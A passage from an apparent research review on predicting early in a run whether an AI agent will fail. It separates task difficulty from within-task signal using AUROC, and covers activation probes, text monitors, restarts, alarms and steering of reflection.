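| Hard task | Hard task | 9 | Tie | 4.5 |
| Easy task | Easy task | 9 | Tie | 4.5 |
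| Easy task | Hard task | 1 | Wrong | 0 |

The predictor scores 90 out of 100, so its pooled AUROC is 0.90. Within either task, every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.50. The predictor's scores distinguish the harder task from the easier one, but not the attempts that will fail from those that will succeed within a task.

In general,

pooled AUROC = w × (within-task AUROC) + (1 − w) × (AUROC across tasks)

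where w is the share of pairs that compare two attempts at the same task by the same model. In the Django example, w is 0.18. In a large benchmark it is tiny, and in the coding collections that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied it never exceeded 0.07%. A monitor could improve from useless to perfect within every task, and its pooled score would hardly change.

The study examined about 164,000 runs from four collections in which agents had attempted the same tasks repeatedly. It trained predictors on the first few turns of 80,036 coding runs by three Llama models and compared their predictions with the failure rate of the agent's other attempts at the same task.

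| What the predictor used | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| First 2 turns of the run | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| First 5 turns | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| First 10 turns | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| First 20 turns | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Results of other attempts, and nothing from the run | 0.95 | 0.50 |

The last row relies on the results of other attempts at the same task, which nobody has when the task is new. It therefore shows how much difficulty could explain, which is more than a developer could predict in advance. A predictor that used only the problem description and the code repository's name reached a pooled AUROC of 0.60 on these runs. On a different collection covering ten kinds of work, a predictor that used only the task's subject and official difficulty rating reached 0.83.

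Published monitors did no better within tasks. One that the team rebuilt from its description scored 0.51 after one turn, and the variants of another scored between 0.49 and 0.52 after the first step. The team also found that some evaluations give the monitor information it couldn't have during a run. For example, when a test checks the monitor a quarter of the way through each run, the timing of the check depends on the run's total length, and failed runs tend to be longer. Testing the rebuilt monitor this way raised its AUROC from 0.57 to 0.63.

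### Activation probes within a task

Activations might contain signs of failure that haven't yet appeared in the text. To test this, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used coding runs that Silva and colleagues had collected for their study of latent programming horizons. Two models had each made ten attempts at 500 tasks. The records include the exact token IDs, so the team could recompute the activations. They stopped each run after 1, 3, 5 or 10 turns and trained linear probes on the last token's activations at four layers.

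The average within-task AUROC was 0.509 for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 0.513 for Laguna-XS.2. Only one setting, with an AUROC of 0.551 for the Qwen model, was significantly better than chance after correction for multiple tests. Probes could still identify the code repository from the activations almost perfectly, and the length of the run with similar accuracy. In the Laguna runs, a baseline that used only the number of tokens and turns so far had a pooled AUROC 0.03 to 0.09 higher than the best probe's, although it too was at chance within tasks.

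For Laguna, the test would probably have detected an average of 0.554 or higher, so it rules out a strong early signal but not one of 0.53. The test may also underestimate what a better probe could find. The researchers left out Laguna runs of more than 16,000 tokens, and they trained each probe on all tasks together, so a probe could do well in training by recognising hard tasks. Training on pairs of attempts at the same task would prevent this, but when the researchers did so with behavioural features, the within-task AUROC was still only 0.53 to 0.55 in the first five turns.

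The same problem affects studies of written reasoning. In *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, Bulut (2026) trained a probe on a 7-billion-parameter R1 model four tokens into its answer, when the probe had almost nothing to use except the problem. Its pooled AUROC was 0.849, but its performance within a problem was indistinguishable from chance on 22 problems with 256 attempts each. According to Esfandyaridoulabi's team, a probe that Bulut adjusted for each problem's average recovered a modest signal later in the trace. *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories* (2026) also argues that early predictions of correctness may reflect the question, and compares only attempts at the same question that have reached the same phase.

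### What this means for the early-abort study

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues contrast their results with those of Ruan and colleagues and suggest that early probes may be detecting difficulty. They didn't test TextCraft, WebShop or any of the three small models, so the explanation is plausible but still needs checking.

We can't tell from the published scores whether the probes recognise failing runs or only hard tasks. TextCraft had 100 tasks with eight runs each, so at most 1% of the pairs of runs compared in a first-round AUROC come from the same task. For WebShop, with 200 tasks, the limit is 0.5%. Even if the TextCraft probe went from chance to perfect within every task, its pooled AUROC would rise by at most 0.005. A probe could therefore score 0.86 with almost any ability to tell failing from successful attempts at the same task. Ruan and colleagues tested each probe on tasks it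 had never seen, so it couldn't rely on memorised tasks, but it could still learn what hard tasks have in common, such as a recipe with many steps.

There are also reasons to expect some real signal in the early-abort study's runs. In the collection with 17 models, failures were easier to predict within a task when the model was weaker, with a within-task AUROC of 0.83 for the weakest model and below 0.5 for the two strongest. The three models in the early-abort study are small, so their failures may be similarly predictable. In WebShop, the AUROC for Qwen3-1.7B also rose from 0.59 to 0.90 in two rounds on the same tasks. The rise could come from the agent's own mistakes or from its first search results, which may show that a request is hard to satisfy. Each task has several runs, so anyone with the original data could calculate the within-task scores.

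The system saves tokens whichever explanation is right, but it matters which successes it gives up. In the Django example, a rule that stops every attempt at the hard task keeps nine of the ten successful runs, which meets a 90% target, and stops half of all runs. But the agent then never solves the hard task, so a target averaged over all tasks does not protect a user who asks difficult questions.

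### When a restart pays

If the software restarts the runs it stops, the within-task score becomes decisive. Suppose the agent solves a task with probability s on each attempt. A monitor stops a share c of the attempts that would fail and a share f of those that would succeed, and the agent gets one fresh attempt each time. The success rate then changes by

s(1 − s)(c − f)

If a monitor does no better than chance at telling good attempts from bad ones within a task, it stops both equally often, so c equals f and restarts add nothing, even if the monitor's score pooled across tasks is high. Restarts also add nothing on tasks that the agent always solves or never solves. If the shop agent answers a question correctly half the time, and the monitor stops 60% of the bad attempts and 20% of the good ones, restarts raise the success rate by 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.2) = 0.10, or 10 percentage points.

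This leaves out the tokens used by the extra attempts. To account for them, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used recorded runs from 250 of the Laguna tasks to simulate a developer with a fixed token budget. The developer chose which task to attempt next, trying to solve as many different tasks as possible. The team then added artificial monitors of known quality, which could stop a run after five turns. A monitor began to help at a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens, and about 0.93 with 5 million. When its errors fell mainly on harder tasks, it needed an AUROC of 0.90 or more. Real monitors score between 0.50 and 0.55 this early, and adding one slightly lowered the number of tasks solved, though the difference was consistent with no effect.

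Knowing which tasks are hard helped much more. With 2 million tokens, the Qwen agent solved 162 tasks when the software chose them by estimated difficulty and token use, and 53 when it took them in turn. This comparison slightly overstates the benefit, because the software knew each task's average token use in advance.

The range from 0.84 to 0.93 applies to a developer who can skip hard tasks and use the tokens elsewhere. On another collection of coding runs, even a perfect monitor didn't help until the budget reached 25 million tokens. Someone who runs each task once and accepts losing 10% of successes, as in the early-abort study, has a different goal and could benefit from a weaker monitor. But if the monitor mostly detects task difficulty, much of that benefit would be available before the agent takes its first step.

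### Monitors that read only text

Text monitors also work for closed models, and they have been catching up with methods that need internal access. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model to monitor coding agents from the problem description and the last eight steps. Its training data include each run's final result and the share of originally failing tests that the agent's code passed at each point, which the researchers measured by replaying the agent's commands. They also trained the monitor to rank failed runs above successful runs of the same task at a similar stage, which controls for the task's difficulty. The monitor raises no alarms in the first 20 steps.

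With a threshold that stopped about 5% of successful runs, the monitor saved 20.4% of the tokens used by an agent built on Qwen3.6-27B. A method based on the agent's token probabilities saved 12.5%, and a rule based only on step count saved 11.4%. Without retraining, the monitor also saved at least 14.6% of tokens on three other models, including the closed model Gemini 3 Flash. These savings are smaller than those in the early-abort study, but the agents, tasks and targets differ too much for a direct comparison.

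Wang and colleagues also restarted the runs they stopped, this time with a looser threshold that stopped about a quarter of successful runs. Restarting from scratch raised the success rate only from 66.6% to 66.8%. By the formula above, either the monitor hardly distinguished good attempts from bad ones within a task, or the agent had mixed results on few tasks, or both. The rate rose to 71.8% when the new attempt could look at the code changes from the stopped run and choose whether to apply them, so most of the benefit came from access to the earlier changes. The researchers kept the old reasoning out of the prompt because they had noticed that written summaries tied the agent to its earlier mistakes.

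In *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals*, Pan, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested two sets of text features on 2,183 web-agent runs by five models. One set counts events such as repeated clicks, loops and error messages. The other measures how much the agent's answers disagree when the software asks it ten times at each step what it intends, what it will do and what it expects to happen. In one run, the agent had to enter a date in January 2030 but kept clicking the button for the previous month. The event counts gave their highest warning at the second identical click, and the disagreement measures peaked two steps later, when the ten answers named seven different page elements.

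In one study that allowed at most 20% of successful runs to be stopped, the best text features caught 44% of failures on each of two benchmarks, counting only alarms at or after the failing step. A method based on token probabilities caught 42% and 40%. Token probabilities aren't activations, so the study doesn't show that text features work as well as a good activation probe. Its scores also pool different tasks and stages of a run, so task difficulty and step number may contribute to them.

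The choice of training labels greatly affected how often the monitor stopped successful runs. If every step of a failed run is labeled as failing, the monitor learns to give good early steps high risk scores. Pan and colleagues instead had Gemini-3.5-Flash mark the first serious error that the agent never corrected, and labeled only the steps from that error onward as failing. At a risk threshold of 0.5, this cut the share of successful runs stopped from around 90% to 28%. Part of that drop occurs because fewer failing labels lower risk scores everywhere. A comparison at equal detection rates would show how much comes from better separation of failing runs from successful ones.

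### Alarms that lower the success rate

Some developers let the agent continue after an alarm but tell it that something is wrong. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, tested this with a small text monitor (AUROC 0.94). When the predicted risk was high, the software either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or carried out the action and added a warning. It could do this up to three times in a run of 15 actions. The table shows each agent's normal success rate, followed by the range across four versions of the intervention.

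| Agent's model | HotPotQA | GAIA | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% → 49.7–54.7% | 18.9% → 8.9–14.5% | 5.8% → 6.9–8.6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% → 66.7–70.3% | 34.4% → 23.3–31.1% | 14.7% → 13.4–15.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% → 34.7–38.5% | 46.7% → 12.2–16.7% | 16.1% → 15.3–16.6% |

No version helped on HotPotQA, where agents answer questions using several documents, or on GAIA, a small set of tasks for general assistants. MiniMax lost at least 25 points on both. The agents improved slightly on ALFWorld, where they nearly always failed anyway.

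Whether an intervention helps depends on how often it rescues failing runs and how often it ruins good ones:

change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d

Here p is the agent's normal failure rate, r is the share of failing runs that the intervention rescues, and d is the share of successful runs that it ruins. The intervention raises the success rate only if p is greater than d / (r + d). In a trial on 50 ALFWorld tasks, Qwen-3-8B failed 89% of the time, r was about 12% and d about 56%. The break-even failure rate was 82%, and the expected gain was 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56, or about 4.5 percentage points. Vasudev and colleagues recommend running such a trial before deployment. The result is only rough, because an agent with an 11% success rate completes about five of 50 tasks, and d is estimated from those few successes.

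They conclude that the monitor's accuracy matters less than how well the agent copes with interruptions, and estimate that even perfect predictions would have added only 4 to 8 points. But their AUROC of 0.94 is also a pooled score from just 21 test tasks, so it doesn't establish that the monitor was good at picking out failing runs. The warning also told the agent only that failure was likely. In ReplayRCA, replacing a faulty action repaired many runs, but that requires diagnosing the error as well as predicting failure.

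### Asking for a second look

A prompt to re-check can be a single word. In *Unveiling the Latent Directions of Reflection in Large Language Models*, Chang, Lee and Wu (2025) gave two small models school mathematics problems, each followed by a flawed solution. They then added one word and let the model continue.

| Text added after the flawed solution | Qwen2.5-3B, correct | Gemma3-4B, correct |
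|---|---|---|
| "Wait" | 36.0% | 58.7% |
| "Alternatively" | 47.0% | 68.4% |
| A neutral end-of-text marker | 32.8% | 25.2% |
| "Answer" | 3.7% | 15.7% |

Every solution in this test contains an error, so the test can't measure how often the same words would make a model abandon a correct solution, which is the harm a false alarm would do. The scoring also favours longer replies, because any reply containing the right number counted as correct.

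The researchers then tried to produce the same effect by changing the model's activations. They subtracted the average activations at words such as "Answer" from those at words such as "Wait", and added the difference once, at the position where the added word had gone. This raised accuracy, but consistently by less than adding the word did. Steering in the opposite direction had a larger effect, so it was easier to stop these models from re-checking than to make them do it.

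### Steering reflection up or down

Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *From Emergence to Control*, derived a similar direction from models' own reasoning traces. They collected activations at the token just before the model wrote "wait", which was often a full stop. For comparison, they took the same kinds of token from places where no reflection followed within 100 tokens. This keeps the direction from merely encoding punctuation. For models that rarely write "wait", they first pasted in reasoning from a model that does. The reflection direction is the difference between the two averages:

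v = (mean before reflection) − (mean elsewhere)

At one layer, they then changed the activations as the model generated its answer:

h ← h + α ⟨h, v⟩ v

The term ⟨h, v⟩ measures how far the activation h already points along v. This formula strengthens or weakens the tendency already present, whereas the web-agent study added the same vector every time. A positive α increases reflection where the model already tends to reflect, and a negative α reduces it. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 500 MATH benchmark problems, followed by the average length in tokens.

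| Model | Unchanged | "Wait" inserted | Reflection raised | Reflection lowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled, 1.5B | 84.1 / 4,755 | 85.5 / 10,122 | 87.4 / 9,458 | 83.2 / 3,716 |
| R1-distilled, 7B | 92.7 / 3,585 | 93.1 / 7,111 | 93.5 / 8,959 | 91.2 / 2,439 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 27.5 / 1,515 | 29.6 / 3,993 | 36.9 / 1,836 | – |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 44.8 / 1,294 | 46.0 / 3,986 | 56.8 / 2,671 | – |
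| Llama 3.1, 8B | 44.0 / 1,613 | 40.1 / 3,771 | 57.7 / 2,887 | – |

Accuracy rose by 9 to 14 percentage points in the models without reasoning training. In the 7-billion-parameter R1 model, which already reflects a lot, raising reflection made answers two and a half times as long and improved accuracy by 0.8 points. Lowering it shortened answers by a third and reduced accuracy by 1.5 points. Accuracy fell again when the researchers raised reflection too far.

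Zhu and colleagues found that steering worked better than inserting "wait", whereas Chang and colleagues found the opposite. This could be because Zhu and colleagues steered throughout the answer and tuned the strength on a tenth of the problems, while Chang and colleagues steered at a single position.

Neither study tests a response to a detected error. The accuracy figures are net results, so they don't show how many correct answers the extra reflection made wrong. A direction taken from science questions worked almost as well on the mathematics problems, which suggests that it controls a general tendency to recheck. Rechecking may not be enough for the shop agent, which could count the orders by order date again, get 41 again and become more confident in that answer.

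Evidence from agents is thinner. Kaur, Padhi and colleagues (2026), in *From Actions to Understanding*, labelled each step of an agent's runs by how well the agent did across several continuations from that step. They then steered a Llama-2-7B agent's activations towards those of successful steps in ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments. Steering once, at the third step, raised accuracy by 1.1%. Running the agent several times and keeping the best result raised it by 2.8%, and two kinds of further training raised it by 4.2% and 6.8%. The test sets contained 360 and 165 tasks, so a gain of 1.1% amounts to a few tasks at most.

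Steering worked far better on the web agent that invented buttons, but there it targeted one specific error, which is much better defined than success or failure in general. None of these experiments used a monitor to decide when to steer, so it is unknown whether steering only the runs that seem to be failing would disrupt fewer runs that would otherwise succeed.
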